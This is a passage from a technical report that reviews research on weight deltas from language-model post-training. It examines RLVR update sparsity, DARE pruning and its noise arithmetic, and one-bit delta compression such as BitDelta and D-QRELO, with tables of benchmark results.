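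Rounding could produce most of this pattern, since principal weights tend to be large. *The Path Not Taken* notes that many of the principal weights that RLVR did change were also among the smallest in the matrix. This suggests that a weight's size matters more than whether it belongs to the leading directions. Counting changes in the 32-bit weights, grouped by weight size, would help settle the question.

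The paper's test of training a random 74% of the weights, described earlier, was part of a larger comparison. The scores are averages over the same four mathematics benchmarks:

| Weights trained | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal only | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| All except principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Smallest | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
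| Smallest and non-principal together | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training the principal weights gave the worst results, but the model still learned, and it scored only about 1.5 points lower than when the other half of the weights was trained. Rounding may again explain part of this gap, since changes to large weights take longer to show up in the bf16 copy used to generate answers.

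### The Three-Gate Theory

*The Path Not Taken* explains these findings with three "gates". The first limits how far each training step can change the model's predictions. The second is the geometry of the pretrained weights, which steers the step away from the leading directions. The third is the bf16 rounding already described.

For the first gate, the paper proves that a small change in predictions implies a small change in weights. Let K be the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after one step. Let μ be the smallest curvature along the directions in which the weights move, where curvature means how strongly the predictions respond to a change in the weights. For small steps, the size of the change is at most about

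√(2K/μ).

The second gate uses a classical theorem about matrices. If γ is the gap between the k-th and the next singular value, the largest principal angle satisfies

sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ / γ,

where ‖ΔW‖ is the delta's largest singular value. With a gap of 2 and a delta of 0.02, the leading directions can turn by at most 0.6 degrees. A similar theorem says that no singular value can move by more than ‖ΔW‖.

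These bounds are sound, but they don't show that training steers updates away from the leading directions. They only limit how far a small step can turn those directions, and they hold for any small step, including an SFT step. They also apply to one step at a time, so the limit for a run of 1,200 updates can be up to 1,200 times as large, which may be too loose to exclude anything.

The steering depends on further assumptions. For a fixed change in predictions, the weights can move further where curvature is low, and the paper argues that RLVR therefore favours such directions. It didn't measure curvature, because this takes too much computation in large reasoning models, and relies instead on earlier work in which disturbing the principal weights sharply reduced reasoning performance. The first gate also assumes that each step is small. When there is no explicit KL penalty, the proof assumes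 that predictions stay within a fixed range because of clipping, a rule that limits how much a step is rewarded for making an answer more likely. In practice, clipping removes the incentive to move predictions beyond that range but doesn't prevent it.

### Rotating the weights without changing the function

The most direct test of the steering changes a model's weights without changing what the model computes. In attention, the value matrix produces vectors that the output matrix takes as input. One can apply a rotation R to these vectors and build the reverse rotation, Rᵀ, into the output matrix. The two cancel exactly because R Rᵀ is the identity. One can also reorder the attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, as long as all the matrices use the same new order.

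*The Path Not Taken* did this in Qwen3-4B-Base, rotating and reordering in layer 20 and only rotating in layer 25. It then trained the altered model with reinforcement learning and compared the positions of the changed weights with those from an ordinary run. The overlap fell to about chance in the two altered layers. It stayed high in all the other layers, as it did between two ordinary runs.

The altered model initially gave the same answers as the original, so if the task and the model's initial behaviour alone determined which entries change, the overlap would have survived. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the layout of the pretrained weights also influences which entries change.

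This is weaker evidence that the leading directions steer the updates. The rotation preserves every singular value and rotates the singular directions along with the weights. But it changes the sizes of individual entries, and therefore which ones can record a small update in bf16. Adam also treats each entry separately, so its steps depend on the choice of coordinates. Reordering the heads is even weaker evidence, because the same weights could change as before, just in different positions. A stronger test would undo the rotation and reordering after training and compare the 32-bit deltas.

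### Which part of the change carries the skill

Qi and colleagues tested what the changes to the singular values contribute. They rewrote each delta in terms of the base matrix's own singular directions:

P = U_baseᵀ ΔW V_base.

The diagonal entries of P strengthen or weaken existing links between an input direction and its output direction. The off-diagonal entries link input directions to different output directions. In matrices that aren't square, part of the delta can also lie outside these directions. The researchers removed the diagonal part and tested the models on five mathematics benchmarks. In 24 of the 25 training stages that had improved the score by at least a point, the edited model scored within 4.3 points of the unedited model.

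But in most of these stages, the diagonal part made up at most about 1% of the delta's squared size, and removing a random part of the same size also made no clear difference. Only two stages had a diagonal large enough for a useful comparison. In one of them, Klear-Reasoner, removing the diagonal lowered the score by 4.3 points, while removing a random part of the same size lowered it by 15.2, so the diagonal mattered unusually little for its size.

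The other stage, the exception among the 25, distilled DeepSeek-R1 into a small Qwen model. Without the diagonal, the model's score fell by 20.3 points. It kept changing its approach without reaching an answer, and it wrote "Wait" an average of 172 times per response, up from 46.

When reinforcement learning or preference training followed SFT, it mostly moved the weights in new directions. In 6 of 12 cases, its off-diagonal changes pointed slightly against those from SFT, reversing them a little. In 3 cases they pointed slightly the same way, and in the other 3 the alignment was no different from chance.

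### What singular values leave out

A matrix can keep all its singular values and do something completely different. Swapping two of its outputs, for example, leaves the spectrum untouched but sends the results to the wrong places. He and Cao's experiments show how much this can matter in a language model. They edited an instruction-tuned and a distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

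| Edit | Instruction-tuned | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 62.9% |
| Rescaled singular values from the base | 85.6% | 69.5% |
| Rescaled singular values from a different pretrained model | 0% | 0% |
| Input or output directions reset to the base's, but not both | 0% | 0% |
| The reset directions turned to match the others | 84.5% | 61.5% |

The first edit shows that the detailed changes to these models' singular values weren't necessary. The distilled model's gain may come from shorter answers, since the scaling affects answer length and the test cut answers off at 1,024 tokens.

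Resetting the directions on one side of the attention matrices reduced accuracy to zero, even though it left every singular value unchanged. He and Cao conclude that the shared rotation encodes what the model learned. A simpler explanation is that the edit broke the pairing between inputs and outputs that any matrix depends on, including those in the base model.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

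Fine-tuning on a new task often damages older skills. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may preserve these skills better than SFT because it changes fewer weights. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this and similar explanations. They trained many versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. When both methods reached the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning with GRPO preserved older skills much better than SFT did.

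To look for the cause, the researchers used a small network that had learned to classify clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. The network answers the parity question with a digit, and any digit of the right parity counts as correct, so the task has many solutions. If the network answers 4 for an image of a 4, it is already correct and reinforcement learning doesn't push it to change, but an SFT dataset may train it to answer 8 instead. The researchers trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much worse it got at classifying clothing.

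The KL divergence between the old and new predictions on the digit task was the best predictor of forgetting. A curve based on it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The delta's largest singular value explained only 58%, and the sum of the absolute weight changes explained 34%. Some large weight changes caused much less forgetting than some small ones. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation.

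SFT on the correct labels closest to the network's original predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning's advantage seems to come from the answers it trains on. In the chemistry experiments, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while SimPO, which used answers from elsewhere, behaved like SFT. Yet the SimPO model in *The Path Not Taken* had the same stable spectrum as the RLVR models. The two SimPO results come from different models and tasks, but together they suggest that a model can forget even when its spectrum stays stable.

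## Pruning the delta

Pruning experiments test how many of the weight changes from post-training a model needs. In many models from 2023, researchers could undo a random 90% of the changes with little loss of performance if they enlarged the rest.

### How DARE works

DARE, which Yu and colleagues introduced, needs no data and no further training. It has three steps:

1. Set each entry of the delta to zero with probability p, independently of the others.
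2. Multiply every remaining entry by 1/(1−p).
3. Add the result to the base weights.

At p = 0.9, about one entry in ten remains, and it is ten times as large as before.

The rescaling keeps each layer's output the same on average. For a single output, the delta adds up contributions cⱼ = Δwⱼxⱼ, one for each input. DARE turns a contribution into 0 with probability p and into cⱼ/(1−p) with probability 1−p, so its expected value is

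p · 0 + (1−p) · cⱼ/(1−p) = cⱼ.

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the expected total is also unchanged, whatever the input. Yu and colleagues call this a "rough proof" of why DARE works. But the proof describes the average over many random prunings, and a user of DARE prunes only once, so the result in practice depends on how far that pruning lands from the average.

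### How much noise DARE adds

After DARE, the expected square of a contribution is (1−p) · cⱼ²/(1−p)², or cⱼ²/(1−p). Subtracting the square of the mean, cⱼ², leaves a variance of cⱼ² · p/(1−p). Because DARE drops the entries independently, the variances add up:

variance = p/(1−p) · Σcⱼ².

The factor p/(1−p) is 1 at p = 0.5, 9 at p = 0.9 and 99 at p = 0.99. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it grows about tenfold between p = 0.5 and p = 0.99.

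In the small example from the start of this report, the delta adds (8, 4) on the input (1, −1, 1, −1). The contributions are 3, 1, 2 and 2 in the first row and 1, 3, 2 and −2 in the second. The squares add up to 18 in both rows, so at p = 0.5 the typical error is √18, or about 4.2. One possible result is:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Added to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
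| Output 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Output 2 | 0 | −6 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The pruned delta adds (10, 2) instead of (8, 4), which is a poor approximation. The approximation is much better in real layers because they sum thousands of contributions and the random errors partly cancel. With 4,096 equal contributions of size c, the delta's effect is 4,096c. The typical error is 64c · √(p/(1−p)), which is about 5% of the effect at p = 0.9 and 16% at p = 0.99.

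Mixed signs make the relative error larger. Contributions of opposite sign cancel in the delta's effect, but their squares still add up in the variance. For 4,096 contributions of equal size, in units of c:

| Signs | Delta's effect | Typical error at p = 0.9 | Typical error at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 4,096 | 192 (5%) | 637 (16%) |
| 55% positive, 45% negative | 410 | 192 (47%) | 637 (155%) |
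| Random | About 64 | 192 (300%) | 637 (about 1,000%) |

DARE doesn't change the base model's part of the output. If that part is much larger than both the delta's effect and the error from pruning, the error may do no harm, even when it is several times as large as the delta's effect. The error is proportional to the size of the delta, so DARE should work best on small deltas.

### What Yu and colleagues found

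Yu and colleagues tested fine-tunes of Llama, Llama 2 and Code Llama with 7 to 70 billion parameters: WizardLM for following instructions, WizardMath for mathematics, and WizardCoder-Python and a smaller code model for programming. They also fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, two older and much smaller language models, on eight language-understanding tasks. They raised the drop rate in steps of 0.1 up to 0.9, then tested 0.99.

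Most of the models performed about as well with 90% of the delta gone. Larger models tolerated higher drop rates. At 99%, WizardMath-70B still worked well on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, while the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions failed. Larger models have wider matrices, which average out more of the noise, but this is probably only part of the reason. Doubling the number of equal contributions from 4,096 to 8,192 reduces the typical error at p = 0.99 only from 16% to 11%.

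The one clear exception to this trend was WizardLM-70B, whose score on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended instruction following, fell sharply at a drop rate of 0.9. Yu and colleagues suggest that this task needs broader abilities, which depend on more of the delta at once, but they didn't test that explanation.

Without the rescaling step, dropping even 30 or 40% of the entries made the models noticeably worse. This fits the arithmetic, since dropping 40% of the entries without rescaling removes 40% of the delta's expected effect. Yu and colleagues also compared the vectors inside WizardMath-7B before and after pruning 90% of the delta. The cosine similarity was above 0.95 with rescaling and about 0.68 without it.

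DARE failed when the delta included continued pretraining. For WizardCoder-Python-13B, Yu and colleagues computed the delta from Llama 2 instead of Code Llama, which made it at least 50 times as large. Dropping only 10% of it reduced the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 63.4 to 0. The variance formula explains the drop, because the typical error is proportional to both the size of the entries and √(p/(1−p)). The second factor is 0.33 at p = 0.1 and 9.9 at p = 0.99, so with entries 50 times as large, dropping 10% adds more noise than dropping 99% of the delta from Code Llama.

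### Adjusting the rescaling

Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DARE the Extreme*, examined the error of a single pruning. For drop rates above one half, their theorem states that with probability at least 1−γ,

|error| ≤ √(2 ln(2/γ)) · √(p/(1−p) · Σcⱼ²).

The second square root is the typical error derived above. With γ = 0.05, the error should stay within about 2.7 times that amount.

As stated, the theorem is too strong for outputs that depend mainly on one contribution. Suppose the only contribution is 1 and p = 0.99. DARE keeps it 1% of the time and rescales it to 100, so an error of 99 occurs 1% of the time. With γ = 0.005, the theorem implies that errors above about 34 occur at most 0.5% of the time. The bound is sound for thousands of contributions of similar size, whose total error is approximately normally distributed.

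Some positions in the input vectors matter much more than others. When Deng and colleagues removed the delta entries that act on a single position in the mathematics model MetaMath-llema-7B, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 64.5% to 48.0%. Accuracy stayed between 61.0% and 65.5% when they did the same for each of five other positions with unusually large values.

To reduce the noise, Deng and colleagues replaced the factor 1/(1−p) with a smaller one, 1/q. This shrinks the delta's expected effect but also shrinks the random error. For one output, let S be the delta's effect and V the variance under ordinary DARE. If the new factor keeps a share s of the expected effect, the expected squared error is

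(1−s)²S² + s²V,

which is lowest at s = S²/(S²+V). In the example at p = 0.5, this gives 64/82 = 0.78 for the first output and 16/34 = 0.47 for the second. The second output needs more shrinking because its contributions partly cancel, leaving a smaller effect under the same noise.

At p = 0.99, the adjustment restored most of BERT's score on CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical. The fine-tuned model scored 56.24, where 0 is no better than guessing. DARE reduced the score to 4.25, and a rescaling factor chosen on labelled examples brought it back to 48.96. A factor chosen without labels, by comparing the outputs of the pruned and unpruned models on one batch of text, gave 45.20. Using labelled examples to choose a separate factor for each layer raised the score to 53.12.

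The output changed least with a rescaling factor of about 56 for CoLA and 30 for a sentiment task, compared with DARE's 100. The adjusted models therefore kept only about 56% and 30% of the delta's expected effect. They still performed well, which suggests that the delta's full strength isn't necessary for these tasks.

On GSM8K, 95% pruning was already costly for some of the 7-billion-parameter models:

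| Model | Unpruned | DARE, 95% dropped | Adjusted, 95% dropped | DARE, 99% dropped | Adjusted, 99% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-7B | 65.5 | 58.2 | 59.1 | 0 | 34.9 |
| WizardMath-7B | 54.9 | 47.1 | 49.8 | 0 | 35.6 |
| Abel-7B | 58.3 | 37.3 | 47.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| MetaMath-Qwen2-0.5B | 42.0 | 0 | 30.7 | 0 | 19.2 |

The adjusted factor helped in every case, but at 99% the models still lost between a third and two thirds of their accuracy.

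Developers can also fine-tune a model in a way that makes its delta easier to prune. Deng and colleagues added a penalty during fine-tuning that pulls the weights back towards their base values. BERT trained this way scored 59.27 on CoLA before pruning and 57.24 after ordinary DARE removed 99% of the delta.

### Dropping the smallest entries

Magnitude pruning keeps the largest entries of the delta and drops the smallest. In the example, the two smallest entries each contribute 1, so dropping them changes the delta's effect from (8, 4) to (7, 3). This adds no random noise, but both outputs shrink because the dropped contributions had the same sign as the totals and nothing replaced them.

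DARE's rescaling factor doesn't fix this. If only the two largest entries remain, each contributes 3. The drop rate is 0.75, so the factor is 4 and the result is (12, 12) instead of (8, 4). The factor is right only if the remaining entries are of average size, but magnitude pruning keeps the largest ones. If the entries follow a normal distribution and their contributions all have the same sign, dropping the smallest 70% and rescaling roughly doubles the delta's effect.

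Yu and colleagues found that with 70% of the entries dropped, rescaling after magnitude pruning reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's GSM8K accuracy from 46.7% to 0.4%. Without rescaling, magnitude pruning still did worse than DARE in most of their tests, especially at high drop rates. Deng and colleagues found the same for the models in the table above. With 95% of the entries dropped, MetaMath-7B had 22.8% accuracy after magnitude pruning and 58.2% after DARE.

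Random pruning is much worse on large deltas. MetaMath-llema-7B has an average delta entry of 0.017, more than 20 times as large as MetaMath-7B's. Its training data included Proof-Pile-2, a large collection of mathematical text, so its delta probably includes continued pretraining. Deng and colleagues also tested WANDA, which ranks entries by their size multiplied by the size of the inputs they act on:

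| Share dropped | Magnitude pruning | WANDA | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 | 64.5 | 64.5 |
| 10% | 63.0 | 63.0 | 51.0 |
| 30% | 61.0 | 62.5 | 0 |
| 50% | 47.5 | 54.5 | 0 |
| 60% | 32.0 | 32.5 | 0 |

Magnitude pruning's error is the sum of the contributions it drops. The error is small if those contributions have mixed signs and largely cancel. For normally distributed entries, the smallest half accounts for only about 7% of the sum of squares. DARE's error also comes from the large entries, because it drops some of them and enlarges others.

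However, magnitude pruning's error grows quickly if the dropped contributions mostly have the same sign. In that case, dropping the smallest 90% of normally distributed entries leaves about 26% of the delta's effect. DARE would preserve the full effect on average, with a typical error of about 6% for 4,096 contributions. Random pruning therefore works best for small deltas whose contributions mostly have the same sign, while magnitude pruning works best for large deltas at moderate drop rates.

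### Compressing deltas further without data

Newer methods combine pruning with quantisation. *Breaking the Compression Ceiling* (2025) introduces UltraDelta, which needs no training or test examples. It sets a slightly lower drop rate for layers whose delta entries vary more, stores each entry in 4 bits and drops entries at random. It then multiplies the remaining entries by γ/(1−p), where γ is usually between 0.5 and 1 and is smaller for deltas with a larger sum of singular values. Like the factor used by Deng and colleagues, γ reduces part of the delta's expected effect in order to reduce the noise.

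UltraDelta also groups entries by their quantised value and prunes each group separately to preserve the distribution of values. According to the paper's formulas, though, every entry in a layer has the same independent chance of surviving, whatever its group. This is ordinary random pruning, so any benefit must come from some other detail of the implementation.

The main language-model tests used fine-tunes of Llama 2 and Code Llama:

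| Model | Test | Unpruned | UltraDelta | DARE at the same drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath-7B | GSM8K | 41.6 | 38.8 | 36.6 |
| WizardCoder-7B | HumanEval | 49.4 | 51.8 | 46.2 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | TruthfulQA | 45.2 | 46.1 | 33.5 |
| WizardMath-13B | GSM8K | 47.3 | 48.5 | 46.7 |
| WizardCoder-13B | HumanEval | 58.5 | 59.1 | 53.9 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | TruthfulQA | 47.0 | 48.6 | 36.3 |

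The drop rate was 95% for the 7-billion-parameter models and 97% for the larger ones. The paper suggests that the gains over the unpruned models come from less overfitting. The gains are too small to establish this, since HumanEval has only 164 problems and a gain of 2.4 points means solving about four more.

Averages can also hide losses on particular tasks. RoBERTa's average over eight tasks fell only from 85.6 to 84.5, but its score for recognising duplicate questions fell from 91.4 to 85.8. In BEiT-3, an image-and-text model, accuracy on questions about images fell from 83.5% to 75.7% at a drop rate of 90%.

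The paper reports that UltraDelta shrank the deltas of the 7-billion-parameter models by a factor of 80, those of the 13-billion-parameter models by 133, and those of T5-base, a small text model, by 800. These ratios count only the stored values. Keeping 5% of the entries gives a factor of 20, and storing each in 4 bits instead of 16 gives another factor of 4, for a total of 80. The file must also record the positions of the kept entries, unless the software can recreate the random selection from a seed. When Deng and colleagues stored the positions for BERT at p = 0.99, the delta shrank from 417.7 to 11.4 megabytes, a factor of 37 rather than 100.

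The claim that a model can lose 90% of its delta is well supported for the lightly fine-tuned models of 2023, but it isn't a general rule about post-training and may not hold for newer models with more extensive fine-tuning. *D-QRELO* tested five models, including instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 and a Qwen3 model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On large deltas, random pruning, magnitude pruning, WANDA and low-rank truncation lost between 36% and 86% of the original performance. Shiromani found that pruning half the entries of a distilled R1 model, whose delta was 12% as large as its weights, did 2.1 times as much damage as a loss-based formula predicted.

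### Does fine-tuning only unlock abilities?

Yu and colleagues conclude that SFT "primarily unlocks the abilities of pre-trained LMs" instead of adding new ones. When they dropped 10% of the fine-tuned weights, base and delta together, WizardMath-13B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 64.2% to 0.4%. They reason that the knowledge must be in the base weights, since the model still performs well without most of the delta but fails after losing a small share of the full weights.

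The amount of noise can explain the contrast. Deng and colleagues give the average entry of WizardMath-7B's delta as 0.0004. If a typical full weight is about 0.01, dropping 10% of the full weights and rescaling the rest adds an error of about 0.0033 per weight. Dropping 99% of the delta adds about 0.0040, and this also reduced WizardMath-7B's accuracy to zero. The estimate is rough, but it shows that the collapse doesn't require special knowledge in the base weights. A network trained from scratch in a single stage would also fail under enough noise.

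Redundancy in the delta doesn't show that the base model already had the ability either. In the example with 4,096 equal contributions, a random tenth of them reproduces the total to within about 5%, whether the ability is old or new. This is possible because the change is spread over many weights. Even 1% of a 70-billion-parameter delta is 700 million numbers, which can hold plenty of new information.

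Deng and colleagues trained two versions of BERT on CoLA from the same base, and both learned the task to a similar standard. After 99% pruning, one scored 4.25 and the other 57.24. The skill was as new to one as to the other, so the difference must come from how they were trained.

*Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) offers another interpretation, that only a few degrees of freedom in the delta carry the target skill and much of the rest is harmful interference. It argues that DARE removes most of the harm from this interference in expectation. But DARE does not distinguish useful entries from harmful ones, and it preserves the expected contribution of both. Its success is therefore weak evidence that the dropped entries were harmful.

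The idea that fine-tuning mostly unlocks abilities is older than DARE. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. They got a capable assistant by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, which could hardly have taught it most of what it knew. The large gain that Gao and Gao saw on logic puzzles after a single optimiser step also looks more like unlocking than learning from scratch.

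Yue, Chen and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) by letting base models try each problem many times. RLVR models did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models solved as many problems or more when given enough attempts. This suggests that RLVR mainly made existing solutions more likely.

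Other results, however, suggest that post-training can teach a model more than a format. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx found that performance on tasks such as mathematics and programming kept improving as they added fine-tuning examples. *ProRL* (2025) reports that after unusually long reinforcement learning, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved some kinds of problems that its base model could not solve no matter how many attempts it had.

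Whether post-training adds an ability or brings out one the base model already had seems to depend on the ability and the amount of training. A model can learn style and format from few examples, while longer training can add skills that don't appear in repeated samples from the base model. Pruning can't distinguish these cases, because it only measures how much of the weight change can be removed without hurting performance.

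## Quantising the delta

Quantisation stores every entry of the delta in fewer bits, whereas pruning keeps only a few entries at full precision. Deltas suit quantisation because their entries span a much narrower range than the weights, so the same number of bits gives finer steps. For image classifiers, *Task Vector Quantization for Memory-Efficient Model Merging* (2025) found that quantising the delta produced much less error than quantising the whole fine-tuned model.

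### How BitDelta works

Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, introduced the best-known method of storing a delta in one bit per entry. It treats each weight matrix in the model's layers in three steps:

1. Record the sign of every delta entry.
2. Replace all the magnitudes with a single number, α, which starts as their mean.
3. Tune the α of every matrix until the compressed model's outputs match the fine-tuned model's as closely as possible.

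The mean is the starting value because it minimises the squared error. With the signs kept, each entry is wrong by the difference between its magnitude and α, so the total is

E(α) = Σ(|Δᵢⱼ| − α)².

The derivative, −2Σ(|Δᵢⱼ| − α), is zero when α equals the mean magnitude. In the small example matrix used earlier, the eight magnitudes add up to 16, so α is 2:

| | Delta | One-bit delta | Remaining error |
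|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | (3, −1, 2, −2) | (2, −2, 2, −2) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| Output 2 | (1, −3, 2, 2) | (2, −2, 2, 2) | (−1, −1, 0, 0) |

On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), the errors cancel, so the one-bit delta adds the same (8, 4) as the original. On (1, 1, 1, 1), the original adds (2, 2) but the one-bit delta adds (0, 4).

If the delta's entries follow a normal distribution, the squared error is 1 − 2/π, or 36%, of its squared size. DARE at a drop rate of 0.9 has an expected squared error of 900%, about 25 times as much. It also takes more space because keeping a tenth of the entries at 16 bits uses 1.6 bits per weight, before counting their positions.

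Unlike DARE, however, the one-bit method weakens the delta on average. The multiple of the true delta that best fits the one-bit version is

α · Σ|Δᵢⱼ| / ΣΔᵢⱼ².

This is 32/36, or 89%, in the example and 2/π, or 64%, for normally distributed entries. The rest of the one-bit delta is noise. A larger α would restore the lost strength but also enlarge the noise, so the α with the smallest squared error isn't necessarily the best for the model's behaviour.

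The third step therefore adjusts α based on the model's outputs. Liu and colleagues ran both models on 800 short passages of ordinary web text and minimised the squared difference between the two models' scores for each possible next token. The signs stayed fixed, so a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters had only 224 numbers to train, one per matrix. Compressing a 70-billion-parameter model took about ten minutes.

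One bit can't represent an entry that is exactly zero. BitDelta gives these entries a minus sign, which lowers every unchanged weight by α. This hardly matters after SFT, which changes nearly all the weights. But if reinforcement learning left 80% of the weights unchanged and moved the rest by equal amounts, the squared error would be 80% of the delta's squared size. Storing the changed weights and their positions would then be better.

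### Results on 17 models

Liu and colleagues report tests on 17 popular fine-tunes with 7 to 70 billion parameters, most of them based on Llama 2 or Mistral. The developers had used SFT, reinforcement learning from human feedback, or training for longer inputs. The main tests were GSM8K, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades conversations out of ten. These are some of the results:

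| Model | Test | Base | Fine-tuned | One bit, mean α | One bit, tuned α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | TruthfulQA | 38.96 | 45.32 | 41.10 | 44.95 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | GSM8K | 13.57 | 22.74 | 18.27 | 20.24 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | TruthfulQA | 44.82 | 52.77 | 41.63 | 51.37 |
| OpenChat 3.5 (7B) | GSM8K | 37.76 | 68.84 | 57.77 | 57.70 |
| Mistral Instruct 7B | GSM8K | 37.76 | 32.75 | 38.82 | 31.54 |
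| Xwin-LM 70B | GSM8K | 52.69 | 40.33 | 50.64 | 40.18 |

With tuned scales, most of the compressed models came close to the originals, and they did better than low-rank approximations of the same size. Compression lowered Llama 2 Chat 7B's MT-Bench score from 6.56 to 6.47.

The losses look larger when compared with what fine-tuning had added. Compression lowered Llama 2 Chat 7B's GSM8K score by 2.5 points, which is 27% of the 9.2 points it had gained from fine-tuning. On TruthfulQA, the same model lost 6% of its gain. OpenChat 3.5 lost 11 of the 31 points it had gained on GSM8K.

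One of the 17 results is unreliable. A long-context Vicuna model with 13 billion parameters has the same scores on six tests as the 7-billion-parameter version, both before and after compression. This is probably a copying error.

### When damage looks like an improvement

Fine-tuning lowered Mistral Instruct's GSM8K score from 37.76 to 32.75. Replacing the delta with a one-bit version with untuned scales raised it to 38.82. Tuning the scales made the compressed model a closer copy of the fine-tuned one, but lowered the score to 31.54.

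Xwin-LM 70B shows the same pattern more clearly. Its untuned one-bit version scored 10 points higher than the fine-tuned model, but only because it had lost most of the fine-tune's effect on this test. The useful measure is how far the compressed model has moved from the base towards the fine-tuned model:

(compressed − base) / (fine-tuned − base).

For Xwin-LM this is 17% before tuning and 101% after. The tuned delta reproduced the harm from fine-tuning, which is good evidence that it preserves the fine-tune. The measure is less useful when the base and fine-tuned scores are close, because chance differences dominate it.

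Liu and colleagues recognised this problem. They attributed the high GSM8K scores of two untuned Mistral fine-tunes to the strength of the base model, and in their main tables they reported a single average for the tests on which base models already do well.

Later work relies on such tests more heavily. *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov, 2025) gives each row or each column of a matrix its own α, choosing whichever better reproduces the layer's outputs. In the small example, every row and column has a mean magnitude of 2, so separate scales would change nothing. They help only if some rows or columns changed more than others.

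Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov tested the method on newer models with five sets of multiple-choice questions. After compression, the average score rose from 69.26 to 70.23 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, from 71.34 to 71.71 for Qwen3-14B, and from 70.74 to 71.00 for Phi-4-reasoning. They present these changes as improvements, but they don't give the base models' scores, so the gains could come from losing part of the fine-tune. Multiple-choice questions are also a poor test of whether Phi-4-reasoning can still work through a long problem.

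### Changing the magnitudes

Tang and colleagues tested how much the magnitude matters, mainly in Llama 3 8B Instruct. When they moved α away from the mean, scores on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and HumanEval fell sharply. But when they drew each entry's magnitude at random from a distribution with the same mean, the model did about as well as with BitDelta's single value.

A wrong α makes every contribution to a layer's output too large or too small by the same factor, so the errors add up. Random errors in separate entries partly cancel when summed over thousands of inputs, as they do in DARE. The delta's overall strength therefore has to be roughly right, but the exact size of each entry matters little on these tests.

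Tang and colleagues also tried using more bits. They sorted the entries by magnitude into M groups and replaced each magnitude with the mean of its group, so M = 1 is the same as BitDelta. For normally distributed entries, two equal groups reduce the squared error from 36% to 14%. They count log₂M bits per entry, which leaves out the sign, so their "4 bits" means 16 possible magnitudes plus a sign, or 5 bits.

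At this setting, Tang and colleagues report higher scores than those of the original fine-tuned models and take this as a sign that the delta contains redundancy. But there is no obvious reason for a closer copy to beat the original, so the gain may be due to chance. In a similar experiment by Liu and colleagues, a Vicuna model averaged 53.36 with one bit, 53.19 with eight bits and 53.13 without compression. Such averages are too coarse to show what the additional bits preserve.

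### Larger deltas in newer models

*D-QRELO* argues that one-bit methods worked well because the early test models had small deltas, with an average entry mostly below 0.0008. In newer models such as Qwen3 and those distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the average is between 0.002 and 0.004.

To find out why, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics datasets of different sizes:

| Training examples | Average size of a delta entry |
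|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.00049 |
| 300,000 | 0.00105 |
| 5 million | 0.00149 |
| 14 million | 0.00215 |

Earlier compression methods did worse as the deltas grew. The paper also reports that the deltas' entropy rose from 8.9 to 9.8 and concludes that they became richer in information. However, spreading the same pattern over a wider range of values can also raise entropy, so this isn't strong evidence of added complexity.

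Scaling up a delta increases the absolute error of one-bit quantisation in proportion, because α grows with the entries and the relative error stays the same. For normally distributed entries, the typical error is about 0.75 times their average magnitude. An average magnitude of 0.0005 therefore gives an error of about 4% of a typical weight of 0.01, while an average of 0.0024 gives 18%, which is much more disruptive to the rest of the network.

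D-QRELO corrects part of the error. It makes a one-bit delta with the mean as α, subtracts it from the true delta, and stores the largest SVD components of the remainder. In the small example, the remainder has the rows (1, 1, 0, 0) and (−1, −1, 0, 0). This matrix has rank one, so a single component is enough to restore the delta exactly.

The same idea applies to real remainders, but they need more pieces. With normally distributed entries, the one-bit version contains 64% of the delta plus noise, so the remainder contains the other 36%. If the delta has a few strong patterns, SVD can find the part of them left in the remainder. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the main tests used 128 pieces, which take up about as much space as the signs. The compressed delta is an eighth of its original size, and the method needs no tuning or example text.

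The results for some of the eight models show how far plain one-bit quantisation can fail:

| Model | Test | Base | Fine-tuned | One bit | D-QRELO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | GSM8K | 5.45 | 88.93 | 39.19 | 84.84 |
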